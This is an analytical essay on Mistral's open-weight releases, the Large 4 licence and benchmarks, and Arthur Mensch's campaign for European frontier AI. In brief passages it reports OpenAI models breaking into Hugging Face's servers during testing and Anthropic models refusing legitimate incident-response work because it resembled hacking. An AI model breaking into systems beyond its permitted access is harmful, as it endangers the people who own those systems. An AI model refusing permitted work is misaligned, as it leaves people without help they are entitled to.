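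| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Public from 29 October | Modified MIT licence |

Mistral released Large 2 under a licence it wrote itself. In *Mistral Large 2*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the licence as allowing "research and non-commercial usages" and adds that businesses could use the model through Mistral's paid service. A university physicist could therefore do almost anything with Large 2, but a chemist at a drug company could not use the download to develop a product. If the complaint about closed models is that they hold science back, this restriction was mild.

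Medium 3 was a bigger departure from openness. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, called it closed and proprietary, but noted that customers with at least four graphics chips could run it on their own machines. A hospital running its own copy could keep patient records in the building. But it could not archive the weights with a published study, so other researchers would need their own contract to rerun the work.

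Safety can hardly explain all of these decisions. Ministral 3B was small enough to run on a phone, yet Mistral withheld its weights three months after publishing those of Large 2, which had about 40 times as many parameters. Mistral more likely withheld them because phone and device makers would pay for the model.

The company then returned to open weights for its largest models. On 2 December 2025 it released Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, under the same Apache licence as its first model (Mistral, 2025). It released Small 4 under that licence in March 2026, describing the decision as continuing its commitment to open AI (Mistral, 2026). It then released open weights for the mid-sized Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters (*Mistral Releases 128-Billion Parameter Open-Weight Model on Hugging Face*). When Mensch wrote his op-ed, scientists could download recent Mistral models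 of every size, but not the newest and most capable one.

### Large 4 on the day of the op-ed

Mistral announced Large 4 on 6 October 2026. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion of them for any one token. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model contains 128 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights, and sends each token through four of them plus one that every token shares. Running the model therefore takes much less computation than its size suggests, but it still needs memory for all the weights, because the next token may go to different experts.

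With the announcement, Mistral opened a preview through its online service and promised the weights by the end of the month. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gave 27 October as the planned date. The weights appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, on 29 October. On 15 October, then, anyone could pay to use Large 4 but nobody could download it, as with most models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though Mistral was already presenting it as an advance in "open-weight performance".

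Mensch has a reasonable defence. A three-week delay does very little harm to science, and his company had publicly committed to releasing the weights and did so within two days of its target. Anthropic and OpenAI have made no such commitment for their leading models.

The reasons for the delay are more awkward for him. Mistral said it was using the time for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it could do. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities took part and had access to the model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Everyone else got the more restricted preview. Anthropic had given a similar reason in April for limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Mistral restricted access for a much shorter time and then published the weights, but it acted on the same principle, that a developer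 may decide who gets a model's full hacking abilities while it checks how dangerous they are. Mensch can't consistently object to that principle, though he can object to companies that apply it for too long or never publish the weights.

Mistral also wanted time to improve the model. It continued training it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns to favour the approaches that work. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, rose from 28% to 41% between the preview and the release.

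*Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mistral acknowledged the model could make it easier to attack other people's computer systems and planned to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. People who run their own copy will get the stronger safeguards only if they install a new version, and an attacker has no reason to. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models, but that rate is for the model as released, before anyone has tried to train the refusals away.

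Mistral saw a risk and published anyway. That may well have been the right decision, since attackers could already download Chinese models of similar or greater ability. A company whose model is far ahead of every open one can't make that argument, because its release would give attackers new abilities.

### What the licence allows

Large 4's licence is adapted from the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. Anyone may use, change, retrain and redistribute the model, commercially or not, with one exception. A company needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4 if it or an affiliate offers "model as a service", which means letting outsiders reach a model over the internet with substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data.

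The exception will not affect most laboratories. A hospital can run the model on its own records, and a chemistry department can retrain it on reaction data and publish the result. But if a national computing centre hosted Large 4 free for university physicists and sold the same service to industrial users, the paid service would probably require Mistral's permission. Cornelißen points out that the licence does not specify when customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", so the centre would be wise to ask first.

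The terms are stricter than those of Large 3, which any company could host and sell. They also do not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to exclude a particular kind of business. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, requires a special agreement only from companies whose group revenue exceeds $20 million. Mistral has no such threshold, although it places fewer conditions on ordinary products than Moonshot.

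This restriction hinders science mostly indirectly. Many research groups can't afford to run a trillion-parameter model and will rent it from a host. If hosts need Mistral's permission, fewer of them may offer the model, and Mistral has some influence over what they charge. Several hosts, including Microsoft, already offer it.

### Training data and methods

Large 4 is much more open than a leading closed model but much less open than Olmo 3, the fully open model the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025.

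| | Mistral Large 4 | Olmo 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public since 29 October 2026 | Public, including versions saved during training | Withheld |
| Licence | Modified MIT, with an exception for hosting companies | Apache 2.0 | None; users accept terms of service |
| Training data | Not published | Published | Not published |
| Training code | Not published | Published | Not published |
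| Technical report | Promised | Published | System card, mainly about tests and safety |

Mistral has outlined how it trained the model, using 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres and text in more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. In early October it promised further details of the model's design and the later stages of training, and Cornelißen wrote on 30 October that a full technical report was still to come. Other developers could learn a lot from a good report about how to build such a model. But unless the report also identifies the training data, researchers still won't be able to tell which test questions the model was trained on.

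The same was true of the previous model, Mistral Large 3. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates how open AI models are, records that the model's weights are available but that Mistral provided no information about the data used for pretraining or for fine-tuning, the later stage that trains a model to follow instructions.

Mistral scored 18 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual rating of what developers disclose, down from 55 the year before. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, although both keep the weights of their leading models closed. Changes to the index may explain some of Mistral's fall, but its 37-point drop was about twice the average developer's. The index's 100 indicators range from the origin of the training data to how a company handles misuse. Only a few depend on whether people can download the model, so a company can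 publish its weights and still score badly. The rating predates Large 4, and the promised technical report could raise the next score.

Mistral's own record on openness is the weakest part of Mensch's position. The company does far better than the American leaders on open weights, but it scored lower than two of them on disclosure in the most recent rating. The case against secrecy about training data is also stronger than the case against withholding the weights of the newest models.

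Mistral's reasons for delaying the weights do not explain withholding the training data either. Red-teaming has to happen before a release, so it is no reason to withhold the data afterward, and telling researchers which exams were in the training data would not help anyone hack a computer. AI companies commonly treat their choice of data as a trade secret, and publishing a list can also invite copyright claims. Those are understandable commercial reasons, but Anthropic and OpenAI could give them too.

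Mistral also says that Large 4 has a "clear lineage from inception to release", meaning that customers can know where it came from. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for that. For example, they would need to see the training data to check that Mistral had not trained the model on another company's outputs.

### How far Large 4 is behind

On 27 October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a harder version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Cornelißen gives Large 4's score as 26. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The best models whose weights were already public, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller closed models, scored 36.

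Large 4 was behind the Chinese models when the op-ed appeared, too. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported on 9 October that the preview had scored 38 on the earlier version of the index, below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. It was still the best model from any country other than the United States and China. (The 38 and the 26 come from different sets of tests, so the model did not get worse.)

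The gap is especially wide in science. One of the new tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, consists of 70 research tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer. A task counts only if every part of the result passes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tried scored below 10%. The gap was much smaller on the physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, where the best open-weight model solved more than half as many problems as Astra. A long research task gives a weaker model many more chances to make a mistake that spoils the whole result than a calculation with one answer does.

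The gap's apparent size depends a good deal on the choice of tests. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the old index and 12 behind on the new one. Both figures understate the gap. The 12-point figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights and was promising them by 4 November. The best model that people could download on 27 October was 26 points behind. These results make Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months look optimistic for scientists with hard, many-step tasks, though nobody can convert index points directly into months.

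Mistral's claims for Large 4 are strongest in programming. It calls the model the best open-weight one for coding, and Large 4 scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 40% for GLM-5.3. Results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept a model's changes, are less clear. Mistral's chart puts Large 4 at 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%, but Artificial Analysis measured 28% for a version of the DeepSeek model at its highest effort setting. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was also the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But on the combined cybersecurity index Mistral published, Large 4 scored 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%.

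Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, described Large 4 in Franzen's article as "at the frontier of open weight models". That is fair, since it leads some tests and trails others by a few points. But Large 4 is not a frontier model in the ordinary sense, which is a problem for the op-ed. Either science needs frontier models and Mistral does not yet make them, or Large 4 is good enough for most scientists and frontier models are not indispensable to them. Mensch could reply that Mistral is catching up and will publish a true frontier model when it has one. The jump of 13 percentage points in three weeks makes that easier to believe, but until Mistral has a model ahead of everyone else's, no one can say whether it would give that model away.

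### Choosing a model for a laboratory

A laboratory that wanted both openness and frontier capability in October 2026 could not get them from a single model, but it could use two. A mathematician can look for a proof with the best closed model and then check it in Lean. A hospital group that has to keep patient records private and rerun its study in five years is better off with open weights, even if the model makes more mistakes. Projects that need both are harder, such as a long analysis of confidential data that only a frontier model can complete reliably. Researchers then have to simplify the task, do more of the work by hand, or persuade the owner of a closed model to offer unusually strong guarantees.

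A lower score does not always mean a less useful model, because closed models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but these refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai. Closed models could also refuse to help biologists who study dangerous viruses, although the same refusals may stop someone who wants to cause harm.

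Two Chinese models with open weights scored six points higher than Large 4, so it is not the obvious choice for a scientist who needs open weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also much cheaper in Artificial Analysis's tests, at $0.60 a task compared with $2.06 for Large 4, although GLM-5.3 cost $5.01. Stock questions whether companies can trust Chinese models, which he says someone could tweak to leak secrets, and he warns that China may restrict exports. A laboratory can reduce the risk of leaks by running the model on computers with no outside connection. Stock also says that nobody can cut off access to weights once they are public, so a Chinese export ban could only stop a laboratory from getting the next version.

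The standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, and a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely, needs four. Groups without such machines can pay Mistral to run it, at $0.70 per million tokens they send and $2.10 per million they receive. They can still save the weights in case Mistral retires the model.

Researchers who need to know what data a model was trained on have to give up much more capability. They can search Olmo 3's training data and repeat its training, but its largest version has 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Large 4.

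## How the op-ed fits Mistral's public campaign and business

On 15 October 2026, the day Le Monde ran his op-ed about science, Mensch also posted an essay on LinkedIn, *Build or surrender*, urging Europe to keep building its own frontier models. According to Cornelißen's summary in *Mistral-Chef* (2026), the essay is about money, security and control of the technology. Both pieces were part of a campaign Mensch had been running since at least February.

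| Date in 2026 | Audience or occasion | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Le Monde and the radio station France Inter, at an AI summit in New Delhi | Warnings about extreme risks are mostly a distraction |
| 6 May | Newspaper readers in several countries, with six other chief executives | The EU should simplify its AI Act |
| 12 May | A National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence | Europe has two years to build its own AI capacity |
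| June | Public remarks | OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that would "solidify monopolies" |
| July | Businesses, on LinkedIn | Suppliers of closed models learn too much about their customers |
| September | Public remarks | Large AI companies use the safety debate to hide their "negligence" |
| 15 October | LinkedIn | Leaving frontier models to the US and China is "a fundamental mistake" |
| 15 October | Readers of Le Monde | Frontier models are "now indispensable to scientific progress" |
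| 20 October | The European Technology Network talk show | Europe will get "leftovers" if it stops building frontier models |
| 13 November | EU leaders at an informal summit | Europe must act immediately |

### Monopoly, dependence and European capacity

Mensch's case against monopoly goes back to Mistral's founding. He testified under oath on 12 May that he and his co-founders had seen an oligopoly forming while they worked for large American companies, and that they started Mistral to counter it (official record, Assemblée nationale, *Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques*, 2026). He described giving away their first model as a technique for decentralising the industry and displacing its established players, so openness was at least partly a competitive strategy from the start.

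Mensch thinks regulation strengthens the oligopoly because only fairly strong companies can afford to comply. Mistral has five people working on compliance, which he called manageable for Mistral but frightening for someone starting a company. European Business Magazine's *Europe's Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels* reports that six days earlier, he and the heads of ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had published a joint call for a simpler AI Act. If Mensch is right, most of those companies are big enough to benefit from heavy rules, yet they want lighter ones, perhaps because their American rivals are even bigger.

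Mensch's explanation of why American companies warn about AI has changed over the year. In February he said they were diverting attention from a nearer risk, AI's influence on how people think and vote, and he dismissed the extreme risks as "still science fiction". In May he told the inquiry that one American competitor was very good at the "marketing of fear". In June he said the motive was to hold back competitors. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Dario a raison »* that almost all of the American AI industry was now making the same appeal. That month Mensch, who did not want development to slow down, accused the companies of using the debate to mask failings in how they develop and deploy their systems, according to the Developpez.com article *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*.

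A company could have all of these motives. But the September charge is hard to reconcile with the February one, because carelessness is only worth hiding if the systems can do serious damage. Mensch could answer that he means ordinary damage, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July, rather than the end of humanity, but he would still be agreeing with Amodei that somebody needs to watch frontier developers.

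Mensch's most specific claim about risk was that Mistral's own models could find all the software vulnerabilities publicly credited to Claude Mythos Preview. That may be true, but Epoch AI's review found that Mythos's clear advance was in turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, which Mensch did not address in his answer to the inquiry.

Events have given more support to his argument against dependence. He told the inquiry in May that anyone using AI in essential services must make sure nobody can cut off access, and that this was not a theoretical problem. A month later the US order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for 18 days. In L'Express' *De Bruxelles à Madrid, l'appel de trois think tanks européens* (2026), Dora Meredith of the think tank ODI Europe recalled Finnish member of the European Parliament Aura Salla's remark that Europe cannot go on building its future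 with tools that foreign governments can turn off overnight. The shutdown was also good for Mistral's business. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* that within days of the order, with Mistral already in the spotlight, Mensch announced a new open-weight model for the summer.

Mensch's case for European capacity is mostly economic. Mistral's use of AI costs the equivalent of 10% of its wage bill, and he told the inquiry that all of Europe would reach that level in three or four years, at about €1 trillion a year. Money paid to American suppliers would fund research in America. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* summarises the alternative he described to building European capacity as a decade of buying from American and Chinese suppliers. In *Build or surrender* he added that European companies already pay American cloud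 and software providers more than €260 billion a year. The dependence is real, but an AI company's spending on AI is a poor guide to what organisations in other fields will spend.

### What science adds to the campaign

Most of these arguments appeal to people who care about Europe or compete with American companies. The argument about science appeals to a wider audience. A chemist in Tokyo has no reason to worry about Europe's trade balance, but she may well mind if she can't examine the model her field relies on. Scientists also expect one another to share methods and results, so Mensch can appeal to a standard they already hold.

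But the op-ed's argument about science also conflicts with another part of the campaign. In *Build or surrender*, on LinkedIn, Mensch wrote: "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." He argued that people who only download models have no say in what comes out next, when, or under which licence. If OpenAI and Anthropic published all their weights and methods, that would resolve his complaint in Le Monde but not the one on LinkedIn, because Europe would still depend on two American companies for the next model.

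Mensch can hold both views, because scientists may need openness while governments need control, but neither view supports the other. A reader could accept the op-ed and still have no reason to want a frontier laboratory in Europe, or accept the essay and have no reason to let Americans download what that laboratory makes.

### General and specialised models

Mistral has invested heavily in specialised models, though Mensch does not seem to have said that they matter more than general ones. He explained the investment at the Paris Air Forum in June, in a conversation with Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury (transcript in *Airbus and Mistral AI*, 2026). A programmer's AI agent can find out within five or ten minutes whether its code works, while an aircraft designer has to wait much longer for a simulation. Mistral is betting on small, fast physics models like Emmi AI's, trained on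 each customer's historical data. These would work with language models, which imitate an engineer's reasoning. For example, a language model might suggest a new wing shape, and the physics model would estimate its drag.

This fits the op-ed if the language model has to be one of the best in the world, but Mensch did not tell the forum that it does. Airbus gets its language models from Mistral, which doesn't yet have a frontier model. Briefly's *A leading European AI startup says its edge over Silicon Valley isn't* summarises an interview in which Mensch said that Mistral's advantage over American rivals in Europe did not come from dramatically smarter models.

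Mensch gave the inquiry a better reason to care about large models. Mistral makes small, cheap models by distilling large ones, and he said it has to train the large ones itself to know what its models contain and to control them. A laboratory that uses only a small model may therefore depend indirectly on a much bigger one. But it is the developer who needs the large model, and that model need not be the newest available.

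The record of specialised models is mixed. The Decoder points out that large general models trained on data from a field have repeatedly beaten specialised models on their own benchmarks. It also describes an exception. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab further trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, on evaluations by Bridgewater's investors. The resulting model reached 84.7% accuracy on financial documents, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Both companies have products to sell, and a frontier developer could probably retake the lead by buying similar data.

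The experiment supports Mensch's July advice to businesses to keep their data in open systems and train their own models, but it counts against what he wrote in October. In the experiment, an open model with the right private data did better than frontier models, and scientists in a field with a lot of its own data, such as particle physics, might be able to get the same result.

### How open models earn money

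Mistral can give a model away and still charge for most of what a customer needs to use it. A bank or ministry that wants to keep its data on site pays for its own machines and licenses software from Mistral that connects the model to its documents and lets the model carry out tasks. Mistral also charges for engineers who adapt the system. Mensch told the inquiry that basic cloud services, such as virtual machines and databases, have very low margins, so a small company has to start with the profitable part of the business.

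Customers without their own machines pay Mistral by the token. Mensch gave example prices of €1 per million tokens a customer sends and €3 per million the model produces, so a job with a million of each would cost €4. He put the gross margin on this kind of service at about 50%, which would leave roughly €2 for research, salaries and the next model.

Mensch estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and brings in about $20 billion a year. Mistral wants a gigawatt of capacity by 2029. The €3 billion it raised in September would cover only a small part of the cost, which explains why it is looking for more capital and why Mensch keeps asking for long contracts. Investors and lenders are more willing to fund a data centre when customers have already committed to using it.

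Mensch talks about governments more than any other customers. Mistral already works for the French state's digital directorate, its employment agency and the Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution. Public spending makes up nearly half of Europe's economy, and Mensch asked the inquiry to direct more of it to European AI companies rather than hand out subsidies. Mistral also works with the French armed forces, and Mensch said it claims no right to decide how they use its products. Anthropic had clashed with the US defence department over that issue. An army that runs a model on its own computers could ignore the developer's restrictions on its use anyway.

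In May Mensch expected Mistral to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, about as much as it was spending on research and development in 2026. About 75% of its sales were in Europe, including 30% in France, so it has a commercial reason to argue that Europe should buy from European companies.

Openness also makes it easier for customers to leave. Ecosia, a German search engine, replaced Mistral with the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs. TOP创新区研究院's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch反对欧洲放弃前沿AI模型，称依赖外部模型将带来成本与主权风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on *Build or surrender*, notes that the switch was badly timed, coming shortly before Mensch's appeal.

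It's unclear whether Mistral would profit if the American companies did what the op-ed seems to want. If anyone could download OpenAI's best model, a bank could use a frontier model and keep control of its data, which would remove one of the main reasons to choose Mistral. But Mistral could also host that model, learn from it and sell engineering work around it. Mistral would probably gain most if its rivals published their methods but kept their weights private, because it would not have to compete with their models on customers' own machines.

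### Where Airbus and CERN fit

Airbus and Mistral announced a five-year partnership on 28 May. What Airbus calls "pizza teams" bring together three Mistral specialists, three Airbus AI specialists and three people who know the business. They work on jobs such as producing maintenance manuals and the documents regulators need to certify an aircraft. Mensch said customers can see gains from work on operations within one or two quarters, but that design takes longer because the company has to change how it works.

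Faury said Airbus had no productivity gains yet and was still spending money, and that its earlier experiments with generative AI had probably cost more than they brought in. He still thought the potential was enormous. His caution is relevant to Mensch's claim that frontier models are indispensable, because Airbus has chosen Mistral's technology and has found it hard to get value from it.

The CERN project resembles the design half of this work. In both cases a partner has data that nobody else has, Mistral knows how to train large models, and both want a specialised model that learns physics. Mistral has disclosed no fee from CERN. It stands to gain experience with an unusually large and well-labelled dataset, and a reputation that would help it recruit physicists and sell to manufacturers.

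The finished model, however, will probably stay private. Mistral promises industrial customers that critical data and intellectual property will stay inside their own systems, and Faury told the forum that Airbus would rather keep its work on products to itself. A model of airflow trained on Airbus's data could be very useful to university engineers. If it stays private, Mistral will be helping a company to keep an advance closed, which Mensch criticises others for doing. He has a fair defence, since the data belongs to Airbus and his customers pay for confidentiality. But a drug company could make the same argument for closing a model trained on its clinical trials, and OpenAI could make it for closing its own models. CERN's commitment to open science gives Mistral a chance to publish a physics model that doesn't contain a customer's secrets.

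### The dispute over European frontier models

Many Europeans think the continent should stop trying to build frontier models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued in her State of the Union address in September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing the most advanced technology. Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, said the same month that Europe should focus on productivity. Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells AI to lawyers, called a competitive European frontier laboratory wishful thinking. He sees models as a raw material and thinks Europe's opportunity lies in the products companies build with them.

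Cost is the main reason. TOP创新区研究院 puts the price of a generation of frontier models at hundreds of millions of euros, and of the next generation at billions. Only 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, with 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. People who want to concentrate on applications can argue that most companies don't yet use existing models. That argument is weaker in science, where nearly half of the researchers in Google's survey already used AI every day.

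Two other arguments for stopping contradict each other. *Sovereignty is not European chatbot*, an opinion piece from VUB, a Brussels university, argues that the best models help to improve themselves, so nobody in Europe can catch up. An analysis from Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argues nearly the reverse: followers can copy the leaders so quickly that nobody can dominate the race for long, so it makes little sense to obsess over it. If VUB's piece is right, Mensch's remedy won't work, but his fear of dependence is all the more serious. If Bruegel is right, Europe could catch up fairly cheaply, but someone else would always offer a good-enough model.

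In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that Europe should aim for the most useful models and for wide adoption, which he compares to a marathon, instead of joining the race. He also thinks that no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the world order, so Europe has less to fear from falling behind.

Mensch replied that Europe had made this mistake before, when it built applications for the internet and left the platforms to Americans. He thought AI could be worse, because nobody owns the internet's basic protocols, whereas a model's owner can raise its price, restrict its uses or withdraw a version. On 20 October he added that applications built on American or Chinese models would give Europe a "big trade balance problem". Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agreed. Constantin reports that Kutylowski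 gave the example of software companies, which now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. Without European models, he said, that money goes to the United States.

Much of this depends on whether models become interchangeable. If several suppliers offer equally good ones, competition will keep prices low and the profits will go to companies like Legora. If the best models stay well ahead, or governments decide who may have them, Mensch is closer to the truth. When asked, even Junestrand said that getting new American models later than American companies do is of course a competitive disadvantage. For scientists, the answer may vary by subject. Models are already nearly interchangeable for tidying up a manuscript, but the model that settled a famous conjecture was not interchangeable with others.

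Europe might also benefit from a model that is only second best. TOP创新区研究院 compares Mistral with Galileo, the European satellite navigation system. Galileo gave Europe an alternative to America's GPS, which the United States had deliberately made less accurate for civilians until 2000, so Europe could no longer be forced to accept American terms. A usable European model would similarly limit what American companies could charge a university. Critics of Galileo asked why Europe should pay for it when GPS was free, and it then ran late, went over budget and broke down for several days in 2019. Models also stay useful for far less time than satellites or colliders.

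The reply to Mensch's essay most relevant to science came from Vincent Sitzmann, an MIT researcher. He argued that frontier laboratories are where young researchers learn the underlying principles, and that their former staff go on to found other companies. Much of what researchers learn there, such as how to rescue a failing training run, rarely appears in papers. Mistral's founders learned their trade at the Paris offices of DeepMind and Meta, so researchers can also learn these skills at a foreign company's branch, at least while the company keeps it open.

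Other critics reject both camps. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects mainly to the idea that Europe should give up almost anything for access to the latest American models, and less to the belief that it must have the latest models. She considers it dangerous to let American models into Europe's factories. The Commission has not settled on a policy. In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages. Three months later, its president said that Europe need not be at the frontier.

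Mensch took his case to the EU's leaders on 13 November. According to 凤凰网, he told them that Europe had the technology and talent to lead, and now needed speed, money and close coordination between member states.

### Whether self-interest discredits the argument

The Decoder wrote that Mensch was "arguing his own book" in the July post, the phrase investors use for someone who recommends what he already owns. The description fits the whole campaign, because he wants Europe to buy more from European AI companies, and his is the best known. He also belongs to a group of chief executives who met von der Leyen in April to ask for fewer rules and easier mergers, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. When he shared the joint op-ed in May, he wrote that the work of Mistral "and many others" in the coming months would affect Europe's prosperity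 for decades, as The Stack reported.

None of this shows that Mensch is wrong, and his opponents have interests too. Cornelißen points out that companies whose business relies on buying others' models also argue against European frontier models. Legora, for instance, would gain little if a government pressed it to buy European models. Anthropic and OpenAI make their money from closed models. Mensch has often answered their warnings by pointing to what they stand to gain, but if that were enough to refute them, it would refute his op-ed too.

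Mensch's business interest is a good reason to check his numbers, and some of them are inconsistent. He told the inquiry that 10% of Europe's wage bill, about €1 trillion a year, could go to AI, and that this would take around 400 gigawatts of data centres. But he had also said that each gigawatt brings in about $20 billion a year, so 400 would bring in $8 trillion. That is about eight times as much, a gap too large for the exchange rate to explain. At $20 billion per gigawatt, €1 trillion of business would need only about 50 or 60 gigawatts. Europe might well need much more computing capacity, but lawmakers should not plan for 400 gigawatts based on that calculation.

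Martin Tisné, who has less commercial interest in openness than Mensch, also argues for it in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (Groupe d'études géopolitiques, 2026). He argues that middle-sized countries become more resilient when they share models, data and tools that anyone can study and modify. But he also thinks that AI models of similar ability are becoming commodities, and that no country except the United States and China can hope to control every layer of the technology. His argument therefore supports Mensch on openness but gives Europe less reason to pay for its own frontier laboratory.

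Mensch has sometimes spoken against his own interest, and those remarks deserve extra weight. He played down AI's role in some sciences when speaking to students in January, and he has admitted that his models are not dramatically smarter than the competition's. Neither remark helps him sell AI models, but he gains a good deal if readers of Le Monde believe that science can't do without them.
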